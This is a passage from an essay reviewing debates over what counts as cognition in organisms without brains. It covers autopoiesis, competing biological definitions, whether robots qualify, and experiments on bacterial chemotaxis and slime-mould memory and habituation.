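They also point to the poor record of the anthropogenic approach. After 150 years of scientific psychology, researchers can't agree on which creatures have cognition, whereas physicists took about as long to get from a sun-centred solar system to the laws of motion and gravity. This is the least persuasive part of the case, because planets are much simpler than minds and biogenic researchers haven't agreed either. Some say all living things are cognitive, while Lyon and Keijzer suggest starting with organisms that guide their movements by sensing.

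The comparison with fruit flies is better, but flies could teach biologists about human genes because flies clearly had genes. It isn't clear that bacteria have cognition, so a researcher who studies them may be learning about something else. Biology alone can't identify the right function to study. Lyon and Keijzer describe cognition roughly as the processes by which humans and other biological systems "come to know the world", and we got our idea of knowing from people.

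Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims report a related difficulty raised by the philosopher Carrie Figdor. She accepts that scientists can apply the same kinds of mathematical model to the flexible behaviour of organisms without neurons, for instance by treating it as feedback control. But she argues that these models leave out how that behaviour is related, by descent or in concept, to the behaviour of organisms we already accept as cognitive.

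A woman adjusting a shower compares the water's temperature with the one she wants and turns the tap to reduce the difference. The equations that describe this may also fit a bacterium regulating its internal chemistry, or a thermostat. The shared equations don't show that the bacterium has anything we would recognise as cognition in the woman. Showing that requires comparing the bacterium with an accepted case of cognition, and humans are the only case everybody accepts. On this argument, even people who would rather start elsewhere have to use human cognition as the reference point for the term.

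Sims cites Figdor's earlier work for a sustained argument that nobody can dismiss biologists' use of psychological words for simple organisms as mere metaphor without assuming the point in dispute, so Figdor isn't simply hostile to such language.

I think Lyon and Keijzer can accept human cognition as the anchor for the word "cognition" without giving up the biogenic approach. People first identified heat by how it feels, and that feeling determined what physicists were trying to explain. But the feeling was a poor guide to what heat is, and physicists made progress by studying gases and engines. Similarly, human cognition could determine what the word refers to while researchers use biology to guide the theory.

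But this reply requires biogenic researchers to show that what they find in a bacterium is related to the human case in the right way. Lyon and Keijzer offer some evidence of a connection. The system that steers a bacterium works by adding chemical groups to molecules and removing them, and neurons process signals internally by similar means. But cells use this kind of chemistry for many purposes, including growing and dividing, so sharing it is better evidence of common ancestry than of a common ability.

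### One subject or two?

Fred Adams holds that cognition must involve concepts, so he thinks that the two approaches study different subjects and that the biogenic approach harms cognitive science. Sims recognises that pointing to skills that don't involve concepts, such as the outfielder's catch, isn't a full reply. Biogenic researchers still have to say what their subject has in common with human thought.

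His answer is intentionality, the philosophers' term for a thought's being about something. Adams also regards intentionality as essential to cognition, but Sims argues that it comes in degrees. At the weak end, an organism's internal states are directed at conditions it is about to meet and needs to seek or avoid. At the strong end, the states have conceptual content, and a person can use them when the things they are about are absent. Sims measures the complexity of these states by how far into the future they let an organism adapt its behaviour, so a state that reaches minutes ahead is more complex than one that reaches seconds ahead. If he is right, biogenic and anthropogenic researchers are studying the same capacity, the former starting from its weak end and the latter from its strong end.

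The proposal would also answer the complaint that the biogenic approach makes everything cognitive. Sims says that even if every organism does some things that are directed at the future in this way, that doesn't mean everything it does is directed at the future in this way.

However, the measure gives some strange results. An oak forms buds months before they open in spring, while a goalkeeper's dive anticipates the ball by less than a second. If forming buds counts as anticipation, the oak's internal states reach much further ahead than the goalkeeper's. Sims says that looking further ahead requires more interacting levels of control, and he might deny that the oak has them. But then the levels would be the real measure of complexity, and the length of time would only be a rough sign of it.

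Sims's common ground may not suit everyone who starts from biology, either. He assumes that intentionality always involves representation, which many theorists in the autopoietic tradition reject. He also notes that Lyon listed intentionality among the principles of the anthropogenic approach but not of the biogenic one, which he thinks was an oversight. She could reply that he has linked the two approaches by adding an anthropogenic requirement to the biogenic one.

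In a 2006 passage that Sims quotes, Lyon says of the anthropogenic and biogenic approaches that "both are necessary for a complete picture". She has never treated them as mutually exclusive.

### Jays, crows and the starting point in practice

Matsui and Hata apply the distinction to comparative psychology. In a typical anthropogenic project, they say, researchers take a concept and a way of measuring it from human psychology, then devise a matching task for another animal to find out whether the species has the ability and how its version compares with ours. In a biogenic project, researchers start with something the animal does in its own life and ask what the behaviour does for the animal, what information in the environment makes it possible, and how the animal's body contributes.

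The mirror test shows what can go wrong with the first kind of project. An experimenter puts a mark on an animal where the animal can see it only in a mirror, then watches whether it examines the spot on its own body. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it can't reach the mark or doesn't care about it.

As an example of biogenic research, Matsui and Hata describe work on jays that hunt moths camouflaged against trees. Alan Kamil and colleagues showed in the laboratory that the birds find more moths by becoming more sensitive to particular wing patterns. This is selective attention, a concept from human psychology, but the research still counts as biogenic because it began with how jays find food.

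Researchers have taken both approaches to New Caledonian crows, which make stick tools in the wild to pull insects out of decaying wood. In some studies, researchers examined how a bird can control a stick with a rigid beak, and found that a straight beak and a wide overlap between the two eyes' fields of view help. In other studies, researchers tested whether crows can infer a hidden cause, as people do. Matsui and Hata point out that some of the same researchers have worked on both questions.

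The distinction doesn't always show in a finished experiment. Two laboratories could run the same test on jays, one because its staff were curious about moths and the other because they were curious about human attention. This fits Lyon's claim that she is classifying starting points, but it means any benefit of the biogenic approach has to come from the questions it leads people to ask. Matsui and Hata give some plausible examples. Nobody would think of studying the signals of electric fish by looking for a human equivalent, since people can't perceive them. A slime mould avoids its own slime trail, and a researcher who assumed that navigation requires a mental map would see no cognition there to study.

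Matsui and Hata say that comparative psychology leans towards the anthropogenic approach. This seems likely, though they support it with examples rather than a count of studies. They also admit that biogenic work is less systematic so far and could end up as a collection of unrelated findings.

Their boldest claim is that the biogenic approach removes the need to interpret behaviour as cognitive or not, because cognition becomes "a natural fact found within the coupling of organisms and their environment". This follows only if cognition is defined as such a coupling, and that definition needs its own defence. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that researchers should critically assess whether the processes behind a behaviour are cognitive, which is hard to do without interpreting the behaviour.

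Matsui and Hata are more cautious about continuity, drawing on James, whom Lyon and Keijzer themselves cite as a biogenic thinker. James argued that consciousness, however faint at first, was something entirely new when it appeared, so the gradually increasing complexity of nervous systems couldn't explain it away. Matsui and Hata think the same warning applies to cognitive abilities, and ask what it would mean for an animal to be half self-aware. Lyon's first principle lets a researcher trace human thought back through ever simpler ancestors, but it doesn't settle whether the earliest of them had a little cognition or none.

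## Can biology supply a definition, and does it make all life cognitive?

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that being alive already involves cognition, so even the earliest organisms had it. They based this claim on autopoiesis, a living system's continual production of itself. Maturana coined the word from the Greek for "self" and "production".

### How a cell makes itself

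A bacterium takes in small molecules through its membrane. Reactions inside turn some of them into parts of the bacterium, including the enzymes that speed up the reactions and the fatty molecules that form the membrane. The membrane keeps the parts close enough together to keep reacting. The parts wear out, so the reactions have to keep replacing them or the bacterium eventually falls apart.

In *The embodied transcendental*, Khachouf, Poletti and Pagnoni (2013) take three conditions for autopoiesis from Varela's later writings. A network of chemical reactions must regenerate at least some of the system's components, the system must have a semipermeable boundary, and reactions inside that boundary must produce the boundary itself. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own components. A candle flame comes closer, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it,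 but it has no semipermeable boundary.

An autopoietic system needs matter and energy from outside. Some of what it meets there will keep it going and some will destroy it, so it has to act in ways that bear on its own survival. Maturana defined a cognitive system as one that can act "with relevance to the maintenance of itself" within some range of interactions. Every living system can do that, so by this definition every living system is cognitive. In the passage that Dodig-Crnkovic quotes, Maturana concludes that "living as a process is a process of cognition", with or without a nervous system.

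An oak, a slime mould and a bacterium all qualify as cognitive under this definition, without any test of whether they learn or remember. A floor-cleaning robot doesn't qualify, even if it maps the room, because people make its parts and replace them when they break.

The theory doesn't exclude machines as such. Maturana and Varela called living things "autopoietic machines", and Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, saw building artificial living beings as a way to test competing claims about life. *Synthetic cell research* recommends doing this with simple chemical cells, partly to explore the claim that living is a process of cognition. Such a cell could show whether a system that makes itself also selects its nutrients or adapts to change, but not whether those abilities count as cognition.

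It is less clear whether a self-making machine would have to be made of chemicals. In the Game of Life, a computer program, each square on a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. One pattern of five squares, the glider, re-forms itself every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* applies Maturana and Varela's theory to this pattern and tries to map its complete "cognitive domain". Anyone who finds it absurd to credit five squares with cognition can require chemical reactions, as Khachouf and colleagues' wording does, but should then explain why chemistry matters.

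### Does "cognitive" then mean any more than "alive"?

The usual objection to equating cognition with life is that the word "cognitive" becomes redundant. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, quote di Primio and colleagues: "Seeing cognition everywhere is virtually equivalent to seeing it nowhere in particular." Van Duijn and colleagues argue that if cognition is the same as autopoiesis, explaining cognitive behaviour just becomes explaining life. They also want to distinguish the cognitive processes of a rabbit from those of a carrot.

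Two terms can apply to exactly the same things without meaning the same, so the charge of redundancy is premature. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, but this has to be proved. Oest's *Life–Mind Continuity* separates the question of which things are alive and which have minds from the question of what properties make something alive or minded. Maturana's definition of a cognitive system doesn't contain the word "alive", so his claim that living systems are cognitive is a conclusion he argues for, though briefly.

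The example of the rabbit and the carrot doesn't settle the question either, since a word can be useful without distinguishing the things it covers. Maturana's definition has a more serious problem with processes within a single rabbit. Hearing a fox in time to run and digesting a carrot both help to maintain the rabbit. Most people who study cognition want to count the hearing but not the digestion, and the criterion of "relevance to the maintenance of itself" gives them no basis for excluding digestion.

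Researchers influenced by Maturana and Varela disagree about whether life is enough for cognition. According to Oest, the philosopher Evan Thompson holds that all living things, and only living things, have minds, because every organism engages in "sense-making", which roughly means treating parts of its surroundings as good or bad for its survival. Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo agree that organisms make sense of their surroundings, but think cognition also requires a nervous system.

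It is easy to confuse the claim that all living things are cognitive with the claim that only living things are. Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Oest discusses, used "weak continuity" for the view that everything with a mind is alive, although some living things have no mind. A person could accept weak continuity and reject Maturana's view. She could also accept that all organisms are cognitive and think that some robots are too. Evidence that slime moulds remember things supports the claim that all life is cognitive, but it has no bearing on whether robots are cognitive.

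### Self-production without cognition

In 2004 Paul Bourgine and John Stewart tried to separate autopoiesis from cognition with a mathematical model of a very simple cell. As Khachouf and colleagues describe it, a chemical A enters through the membrane, and two molecules of A combine to make one of B. The membrane consists of C, which also speeds up this reaction. Occasionally a molecule of C decays into D and drops out, leaving a hole. If a molecule of B reaches the edge of a hole, it turns into C and repairs the membrane.

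Whether the cell lasts depends on the relative speed of these two processes. Suppose ten molecules of C drop out of the membrane every minute. The membrane holds if B repairs ten places a minute, but if B repairs only eight, the damage grows by two places a minute until the holes pass a threshold and the cell collapses.

The model cell makes its own components and its own boundary, so it meets the conditions for autopoiesis. But when A runs short, it neither moves nor changes how it works. Bourgine and Stewart thought that cognition needs some link between sensing and acting, so they concluded that this cell is autopoietic but not cognitive.

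A defender of Maturana could reply that a simulated cell doesn't really produce anything. Bitbol and Luisi (2004), in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition*, avoid this reply by using real chemistry. Their example is a vesicle, a tiny bag with a wall of soap-like molecules. The water around it contains a precursor that dissolves easily in the wall and splits there into more wall molecules. The wall grows until the vesicle divides into smaller ones.

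The vesicle makes more of itself, but it has no metabolism to select useful substances from its surroundings and get rid of waste. Bitbol and Luisi regard that selection as the beginning of cognition, so they deny that the vesicle is cognitive. They also deny that it is alive, because they think life requires at least the lowest level of cognition as well as autopoiesis.

Thompson answers, as Khachouf and colleagues report, that this may only be a disagreement about terms. If "autopoiesis" requires a complex metabolic network, then neither the model cell nor the vesicle has it, and autopoiesis, life and cognition can remain equivalent. This isn't unreasonable, since Maturana and Varela were trying to describe living cells, not vesicles. However, if theorists can narrow the term whenever they find something that makes itself but shows no cognition, no example could ever count against the equivalence.

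### Sensing, acting and staying viable

Bourgine and Stewart also proposed a definition. As Bourgine (2010) words it, a system is cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions "in a specific way, so as to satisfy a viability constraint". A viability constraint is a limit the system must stay within, such as a range of temperatures or a minimum store of energy. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* calls this definition more precise than Neisser's but still contested.

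The definition does seem to include machines. Suppose a floor-cleaning robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and the longest trip home uses 10% of its battery. If it turns back when the battery reads 15%, it always arrives with at least 5% left. If it waits until 5%, it will sometimes run out before reaching the charger. The first rule links a battery reading to an action that keeps the robot within its limit.

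Many of these robots also have a sensor underneath that detects the edge of a staircase and makes them back away. A fall could wreck the robot, so this sensor triggers an action that helps keep it in existence. This is a clearer example than recharging, since a critic could say that somebody can carry a robot with a flat battery to the charger, whereas a starved bacterium is gone for good.

The thermostat is harder to classify. It keeps a room between 18 and 20 degrees, but it would last just as well in a room at 12. It therefore doesn't meet the definition if the constraint has to concern the system's own survival, but it does if any limit will do, including one that people set for their own comfort. The robot meets the definition in both cases.

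Bourgine accepts that cognition extends beyond life, or at least beyond autopoiesis. He writes that a system can be "autopoietic without being cognitive, and cognitive without being autopoietic". He thinks autopoiesis alone doesn't characterise life, so he proposes cognition as an additional criterion. Unlike Maturana's equation of life with cognition, this would make all living things cognitive by definition without making every cognitive system alive.

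A biological definition may not settle whether digestion is cognition. Food in a rabbit's stomach triggers the release of acid, which helps keep the rabbit alive. Whether this counts as cognition depends on whether the stomach's chemical and stretch detectors provide "sensory" input and whether releasing acid is an "action".

### Moving and metabolising

Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators wanted a firmer boundary between cognition and metabolism, and put it at the nervous system. They argued that neurons carry signals from sensing to movement quickly and without interference from slower metabolic processes. They thought that behaviour without neurons is still part of metabolism. Even a bacterium's swimming movements, they wrote, can be "equivalently characterized as modifications in metabolic paths".

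Van Duijn and colleagues agree that cognition must be distinct from metabolism but deny that this requires neurons. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a molecular system that connects its receptors to the filaments it swims with and briefly retains a trace of earlier conditions. They argue that this system gets its energy from metabolism but has its own organisation, and that it does for the bacterium some of what nerves do for an animal. Anyone who thinks cognition requires a nervous system should say what function a nervous system performs that a molecular system can't.

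Their criterion for the simplest cognition is sensorimotor coordination, meaning movement guided by sensing, where the movement in turn changes what is sensed. They explain it by contrasting two things that *E. coli* does. The bacterium normally lives on glucose and keeps the genes for digesting lactose switched off. When glucose is very low and lactose is plentiful, a control system called the *lac* operon switches those genes on, which changes the reactions that make up the bacterium's metabolism. When it swims towards food, it changes where it is. Swimming benefits its metabolism but is not one of the reactions that constitute it.

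When a woman is hungry, her liver releases stored sugar into her blood, and she gets up and walks to the kitchen. Both responses keep her supplied with energy, but only the walk would count as sensorimotor coordination.

Unlike Maturana's criterion, this one separates digestion from looking for food, but it may draw the line in the wrong place. *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* distinguishes stability, in which a system absorbs a disturbance, from regulation, in which a dedicated subsystem detects a change and switches the system to a different way of maintaining itself. Its examples of regulation include both the *lac* operon and the system that steers a swimming bacterium. If the test is whether a separate part senses and controls the rest, switching genes and swimming fall on the same side of the line.

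Van Duijn and colleagues argue that it makes sense to look for the beginnings of cognition in the coordination of sensing and movement, because evolution expanded that coordination into the behaviour of larger animals, including people. This is a good reason to care about movement, but it depends on what evolved later. The *lac* operon did not lead to anything like a brain, but that does not make it less sophisticated.

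Van Duijn and colleagues are describing the minimal case of cognition, so their criterion doesn't imply that all cognition involves movement either. A man who lies still and plans a holiday isn't a counterexample, because they claim only that abilities like his are founded on sensorimotor coordination.

Robots are a more awkward case, because the sensorimotor requirement by itself would admit almost every robot that moves about. A robot that turns when it bumps into something is guided by sensing, and each turn changes what it will bump into next. Braitenberg's simple vehicles meet the requirement just as easily. But the full criterion also requires the sensorimotor mechanism to be in a body with an autopoietic organisation, which excludes all these robots.

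The next table applies the three definitions to some cases that bring out their differences.

| | Maturana | Bourgine and Stewart | van Duijn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming bacterium | yes | yes | yes |
| Bacterium that can't move | yes | probably | no |
| Carrot plant | yes | probably | unclear |
| Robot that backs away from stairs | no | apparently | no |
| Bourgine and Stewart's model cell | yes, if simulated chemistry counts | no | no |

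The carrot is an unclear case. Its seedlings bend towards the light, which changes how the light falls on them, and this resembles sensorimotor coordination. But they bend by growing faster on one side, and growth is a metabolic process. The criterion works best for organisms that can move without growing.

Synthetic "active materials" are another hard case. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, describe them as self-propelled entities that in some circumstances follow gradients, avoid obstacles, signal and coordinate in groups. They aren't alive, though some of this behaviour closely resembles that of bacteria. McGivern (2020), in *Active materials*, considers whether they count as instances of minimal cognition. He argues that treating them as minimal models means grouping them with other systems that share the same basic features and general patterns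 of behaviour. Minimal cognition then becomes a very inclusive concept that no longer specifies a threshold.

This approach can explain why very different systems behave alike, but a shared pattern of movement is weak evidence of a shared ability. A marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Without mentioning life, Van Duijn and colleagues could exclude many active materials by requiring separate sensors and effectors with some memory between them, but the mapping robot would still count as cognitive.

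### A toolkit in place of a threshold

Researchers can also study cognition in simple organisms without choosing one ability to mark where it begins. In *Reframing cognition* (2021), Pamela Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin introduced a collection of papers on basal cognition, a research programme to find capacities like memory and decision-making in organisms with simple nervous systems or none. They complained that no existing definition reflected the biological basis of cognition, and offered a working definition that researchers could base measurements on.

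They describe their subject as how organisms become familiar with, value and exploit parts of their surroundings while avoiding harm. They then list a "toolkit" of capacities for producing behaviour, including sensing or perception, memory, valence (treating things as good or bad), learning, decision making and communication. Scientists can study each of these relatively independently, so a biologist can find out whether a slime mould remembers something without first settling whether it makes decisions.

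The 2021 account builds on Lyon's *The cognitive cell* (2015), where she complained that discussions of cognition across species tend to degenerate into "yes, but what do you mean by…". She extended Shettleworth's definition from animals to microbes and contrasted its psychological emphasis with a biological emphasis on what cognition does for an organism that has to stay alive in a particular environment. The 2021 account combines the two by describing both psychological capacities and what organisms need them for.

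It is also more selective than Maturana's. Becoming familiar with something suggests gaining and keeping information about it, which digestion needn't involve. "Exploit" is looser, since a rabbit exploits a carrot by digesting it. The listed capacities help narrow the definition, because a biologist can ask whether a particular organ, such as the gut, learns or decides anything, and expect the answer to differ between organs.

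Most of the list could also apply to a robot. A floor-cleaning robot senses, stores a map and chooses a route. Valence is harder to attribute to a robot, because an engineer can give a blocked route a score of minus ten without the robot being worse off for taking it.

Lyon dislikes the phrase "minimal cognition" and, in the title of a 2020 article, asks what it is "the half-baked version" of. The phrase implies that a complete version exists, which most readers will assume is the human one. A bacterium then looks like an incomplete human, although it is very successful as an organism. The phrase thus brings back the human standard that researchers adopted it to avoid. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* describes the notion of minimal cognition as a response to the habit of restricting cognition to a few animals with complex nervous systems.

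The objection fits the way many people will understand the phrase, but it applies less well to van Duijn and colleagues, who used "minimal" for the earliest and simplest case. A simple case can still be complete, as a canoe is a complete boat. But the phrase encourages people to look for a single lower limit, and the toolkit lets them study each capacity without one.

Keijzer, who had helped write the 2006 paper, later proposed a broader concept than sensorimotor coordination, "cobolism", which he thinks describes a feature shared by bacteria and humans (Keijzer, 2021). As Oest explains it, cobolism is the way a living system maintains its metabolism by systematically drawing in other structures, processes and outside events. Keijzer uses the concept to mark out what cognitive scientists should study, not to define cognition, and he wants them to revise the concept of cognition as they learn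 more. Because cobolism serves metabolism, his field of study excludes robots from the start, but a choice about what to study first is easier to defend than a claim about what robots lack.

### From one framework to "cognition proper"

Dodig-Crnkovic's papers of 2014 and 2026 show how hard it is to combine a biological definition with an interest in machines. In 2014 she adopted Maturana and Varela's definition for her single framework. That was an odd choice, because if cognition is the same process as life, an artificial agent that isn't alive can't be cognitive.

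Her aim makes more sense if the common framework is information processing. She describes both organisms and artefacts as structures whose changes amount to computation, and that description can apply to a robot whether or not it is alive. Fitting the description doesn't show that the robot is cognitive, because on her account practically everything in nature computes.

By 2026 Dodig-Crnkovic's definition had changed. It includes three of Neisser's verbs (transforming, storing and using), leaves out reducing, elaborating and recovering, and adds the purpose of regulating the organism's behaviour and interactions. This purpose excludes a digital camera, which stores pictures without using them to regulate anything it does. It does not exclude the mapping robot, which fails the definition only because it is not an "organism".

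Her explanation for restricting "cognition proper" to living systems mainly concerns materials, such as a shape-memory alloy wire that can return to an earlier shape when heated. She calls such responses "proto-cognition", the physical and chemical forerunners of cognition, and says they lack "self-maintenance and intrinsic normativity". Intrinsic normativity means having standards of success and failure that come from the system itself. She doesn't discuss whether a robot that plans its route is closer to the wire or to the organism.

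Other passages leave more room for machines. She says that definitions should apply to all organisms "and generalize to machines", but then defines mind as an activity of an organism. She also writes that adaptive, embodied artificial systems could emulate mind, and ends by calling for tests of her model in both biological and artificial systems. These statements are consistent if "emulate" means reproducing what cognition does without having it. Her theory would then apply to both organisms and machines, but only organisms would have cognition, which is weaker than her original aim.

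One of her testable predictions is that, if cognition depends on organisation at several levels, disrupting the electrical signals between an animal's cells should impair its adaptive responses, even when the signalling within each cell still works. She cites research on flatworms, which depend on long-range electrical signals to regrow whole bodies from fragments. But such experiments, like her earlier point about chemistry, can't establish what a machine would need, because they concern only what organisms depend on.

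### Does self-maintenance justify the restriction?

A defender of the restriction can make a better case from the word "use", which appears in both Neisser's definition and hers. Using information means using it for something, well or badly. People set the standard of success for a robot. If its owner wanted dirt spread evenly over the floor, the same movements would fail. But sugar is good for a bacterium whatever anybody wants, because a bacterium that gets no food stops existing.

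*Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, a 2025 comparison of biological and machine-learned systems, similarly holds that goals emerge in systems that repeatedly couple their actions to their own maintenance. Khachouf and colleagues report a related idea from Varela, that a chemical becomes a nutrient, with a "surplus of significance", only in relation to an organism that can live on it. On this argument, a robot stores and transforms information but only its owner uses it, just as a wall calendar stores dates for a family. This would justify including the word "organism" in the definition, because only organisms would have any use for information.

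The argument identifies a real difference between a bacterium and today's floor-cleaning robots, but it is less successful at showing that this difference decides what counts as cognition. A soldier who memorises a map on an officer's orders has a goal someone else gave him, but his remembering is still cognition. A defender of the argument can reply that the soldier made the goal his own, and could do so only because he is a living creature to whom things already matter. That may be how people come to have goals, but it doesn't show that a process must serve such a goal to count as remembering or planning.

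The opposing case is clearest if we imagine engineers giving a mapping robot the ability to find its own energy and to make and replace all its parts, including its casing. The robot now maintains itself, and on the argument from use it has goals of its own. But it still plans its route through the kitchen from the same map and by the same steps as before. It seems strange to say that the planning has only now become cognition, when nothing about it has changed.

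A defender can accept this result, because cognition might depend on its surroundings, as writing does. A scratch on a stone is a letter only if it belongs to a system of writing, and an identical scratch made by a glacier isn't one. But people who study how a bee or a robot finds its way usually want to know about the steps themselves, which would be the same in both robots.

Even if the defender is right, the argument supports restricting cognition to systems that maintain themselves, and some of those might not be organisms. *Wetware network-based AI*, a 2026 paper on a chemical approach to robotics and AI, discusses a tradition of equating life with cognition and understanding both as autonomy, a combination of self-production and self-regulation. An artificial chemical system might achieve both. If biologists then called it alive, restricting cognition to living systems would no longer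 exclude all machines. If they refused, they would need a reason other than self-maintenance.

Self-maintenance also comes in degrees. People can't make their own vitamin C, and some parasitic bacteria get many essential molecules from their hosts. A robot that recharges itself and avoids stairs maintains itself too, but far less than people or those bacteria do. Anyone who defines cognition by self-maintenance therefore has to specify how much is enough. Limiting cognition to organisms sets that threshold only by referring to the systems we already call alive.

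Dodig-Crnkovic's restriction is partly a stipulation, though not an arbitrary one. Researchers who want to understand how anything comes to matter to a creature have good reason to adopt it, but those comparing how a bee and a robot find their way would have to exclude the robot from the start.

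## Can experiments on organisms without brains settle the matter?

Biologists have tested bacteria, slime moulds, plants and single animal cells for memory and learning, which appear on most lists of cognitive abilities. Some results are surprising and well established, but other researchers have been unable to reproduce some of the boldest claims. Even a positive result may not settle whether these organisms have cognition.

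### How a bacterium remembers the last few seconds

*Escherichia coli* drifts towards food because it tumbles less often when conditions are improving, a behaviour called chemotaxis. In principle, the bacterium could detect the improvement by comparing the concentration of food at its two ends, or by comparing the current concentration with that of a moment ago.

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland told these apart using *Salmonella*, a close relative. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a solution with a higher, even concentration of an attractive chemical. A bacterium comparing its two ends would have found no difference. But the bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as if heading towards food, and then returned to their usual mixture of swimming and tumbling. A sudden drop in concentration made them tumble instead.

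The cell stores its record of the past in its receptors, the molecules that detect the food. When food binds to them, they become less active, and the cell tumbles less. One enzyme then attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, which make the receptors more active again. Another enzyme removes tags when the receptors are too active. Tagging takes seconds, while binding takes a fraction of a second, so the number of tags reflects the food concentration a little earlier.

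As a made-up example, suppose a receptor's activity equals 5 plus the number of tags minus the sugar concentration, and that higher activity means more tumbling.

| | Sugar | Tags | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Just after the sugar rises | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Several seconds later | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Just after the sugar falls back | 10 | 12 | 7 |

The sugar level is 10 in both the first row and the last, but the bacterium tumbles more in the last because it has just come from a place with more sugar.

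*Thoughts from the forest floor* defines memory as the means by which information is stored and retrieved, which the tags clearly satisfy. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember?* (2025), neuroscientists most commonly define it as what remains after an experience to change future behaviour. The tags satisfy that definition too, but so does the switch in the old mechanical thermostat, whose position preserves one fact about the past. A person can therefore accept the chemistry of *E. coli* and still think that cognition requires more than this.

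### A slime mould and a droplet in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* became famous in 2000, when Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and placed food at two points. Four possible routes connected the two points. The slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until only a single tube remained, along the shortest route. The researchers wrote that cellular materials "can show a primitive intelligence".

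The slime mould's tubes carry fluid back and forth. A tube that carries a lot of fluid thickens, and one that carries little shrinks. Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the same pieces of food, one 6 centimetres long and the other 12. The same pressure pushes only about half as much fluid through the longer tube, so it starts to shrink, which reduces its flow further. Eventually the shorter tube carries all the fluid, although no part of the slime mould has measured either route.

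The method doesn't always work so well. Chris Reid, who wrote the review, and Madeleine Beekman tested *Physarum* on a maze with more than 32,000 routes, and it only occasionally found one of the shortest. When they changed the shape of the maze, the slime mould often withdrew completely and started again, and this time its network always included a shortest route.

In another version of the task, Andrew Adamatzky put food at the centre of a circular maze and the slime mould outside. The walls cut through the agar, the jelly it crawled on, so chemicals from the food could spread only along the corridors. The slime mould followed the rising concentration to the centre by the shortest path, which Reid says is unsurprising.

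An oil droplet can do much the same. In 2010 István Lagzi, Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues filled a maze with an alkaline solution, then put a piece of acid-soaked gel at the exit and an oily droplet containing a weaker acid at the entrance. As acid spread from the gel through the corridors, it created a difference in surface tension between the side of the droplet facing the exit and the other side. This difference set the liquid moving and pushed the droplet through the maze, generally by the shortest route.

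Hardly anyone would credit the droplet with cognition. In both mazes, spreading chemicals had already formed a gradient, and anything that moved up or down it would reach the goal. So getting through a maze doesn't by itself show that something has cognition. Following a gradient isn't evidence against cognition either, since people do it when they find a bakery by its smell.

Further controls can show whether the slime mould is doing anything that the droplet isn't. Some researchers build the walls from thin plastic sheets laid on the agar, so that chemicals from the food spread underneath them. The gradient then points straight at the food, even where a wall is in the way. To get round the wall, the slime mould sometimes has to move away from the strongest signal, which a droplet that could only follow the gradient would be unable to do.

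Reid and colleagues also tested whether the slime mould uses a record of where it has been. They put it in front of a U-shaped trap with sugar on the far side. *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid it, which helps it avoid searching the same dead end again. When the researchers coated the whole dish with slime beforehand, its own trail no longer stood out, and it navigated much less efficiently. In a later experiment, the trail also helped in simple mazes but not in complex ones, where a slime mould that had entered a long dead end was slow to go back over its own slime.

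The slime mould's trail is outside its body, much as the forgetful man's notebook is outside his, so Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein call it extended cognition. Someone who denies that the notebook is part of the man's memory can also deny that the trail is part of the slime mould's. The experiment with the coated dish can't settle this disagreement, because it shows only that the slime mould uses the trail.

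The most direct control would be to compare slime moulds in the same maze after different past experience. An experimenter could put one through the maze twice and compare its second attempt with the first attempt of another that had spent the same time in a different maze. If the first did better, it would probably have learned something about that maze. According to Reid, nobody had tested a slime mould on the same maze more than once as of 2023. The droplet would need the same test, and if it did better the second time, the experimenters would have to check that its chemical composition hadn't simply changed along the way.

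All these controls test for particular abilities, such as using a record of the past, so they would separate the slime mould from the droplet. But a floor-cleaning robot with a map could pass them too, and passing would establish cognition only for someone who already thinks those abilities are sufficient for it.

### Getting used to quinine

The best evidence that *Physarum* can learn comes from habituation, in which an organism responds less and less to something it meets repeatedly. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour separated slime moulds from food by a bridge of agar containing quinine, a bitter chemical that repels them but was harmless at the dose used. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes how each slime mould crossed once a day and was then moved to a new arena with a fresh bridge and fresh food. Other slime moulds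 crossed bridges without quinine. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* used a similar arrangement, with bridges 18 millimetres long.

At first the slime moulds were reluctant to cross the quinine, but over five days their aversion decreased. To check whether they were just tired or their senses had become duller, Boisseau and colleagues gave the slime moulds that had got used to quinine a bridge containing caffeine, which also repels them. They were as averse to it as ever, and those that had got used to caffeine were still averse to quinine. A general loss of energy or sensitivity would have affected both responses.

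Later research with salt suggests that the slime mould may do this by taking in some of the repellent, which then circulates through its body and changes how it responds to more. A slime mould that has never been exposed to the repellent can fuse with one that has, and the combined organism crosses the bridge as though used to the repellent. Vogel and Dussutour described this as passing on a learned behaviour. Reid objects that after fusing there is only one slime mould, with thoroughly mixed contents, so there is no other organism to pass the behaviour on to.

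The simplicity of absorbed salt doesn't rule it out as a memory, since any explanation of learning has to include some physical change. In animals, this is often a change in the connections between neurons. If finding the mechanism showed that an organism hadn't learned, neuroscientists would have to conclude that people don't learn either. The result isn't stable, which is a better reason for caution. In a study published a year later, slime moulds that were repeatedly exposed to salt became more likely to avoid it, perhaps because more salt had built up inside them.

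*Physarum* also seems to keep track of time. In another experiment, researchers exposed it to cold, dry air at regular intervals, for example every hour, and it slowed down each time. After three exposures, it slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air hadn't changed. It soon stopped doing this, but a single exposure six hours later made it start slowing down at regular intervals again. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, report anticipation in a different single-celled organism.

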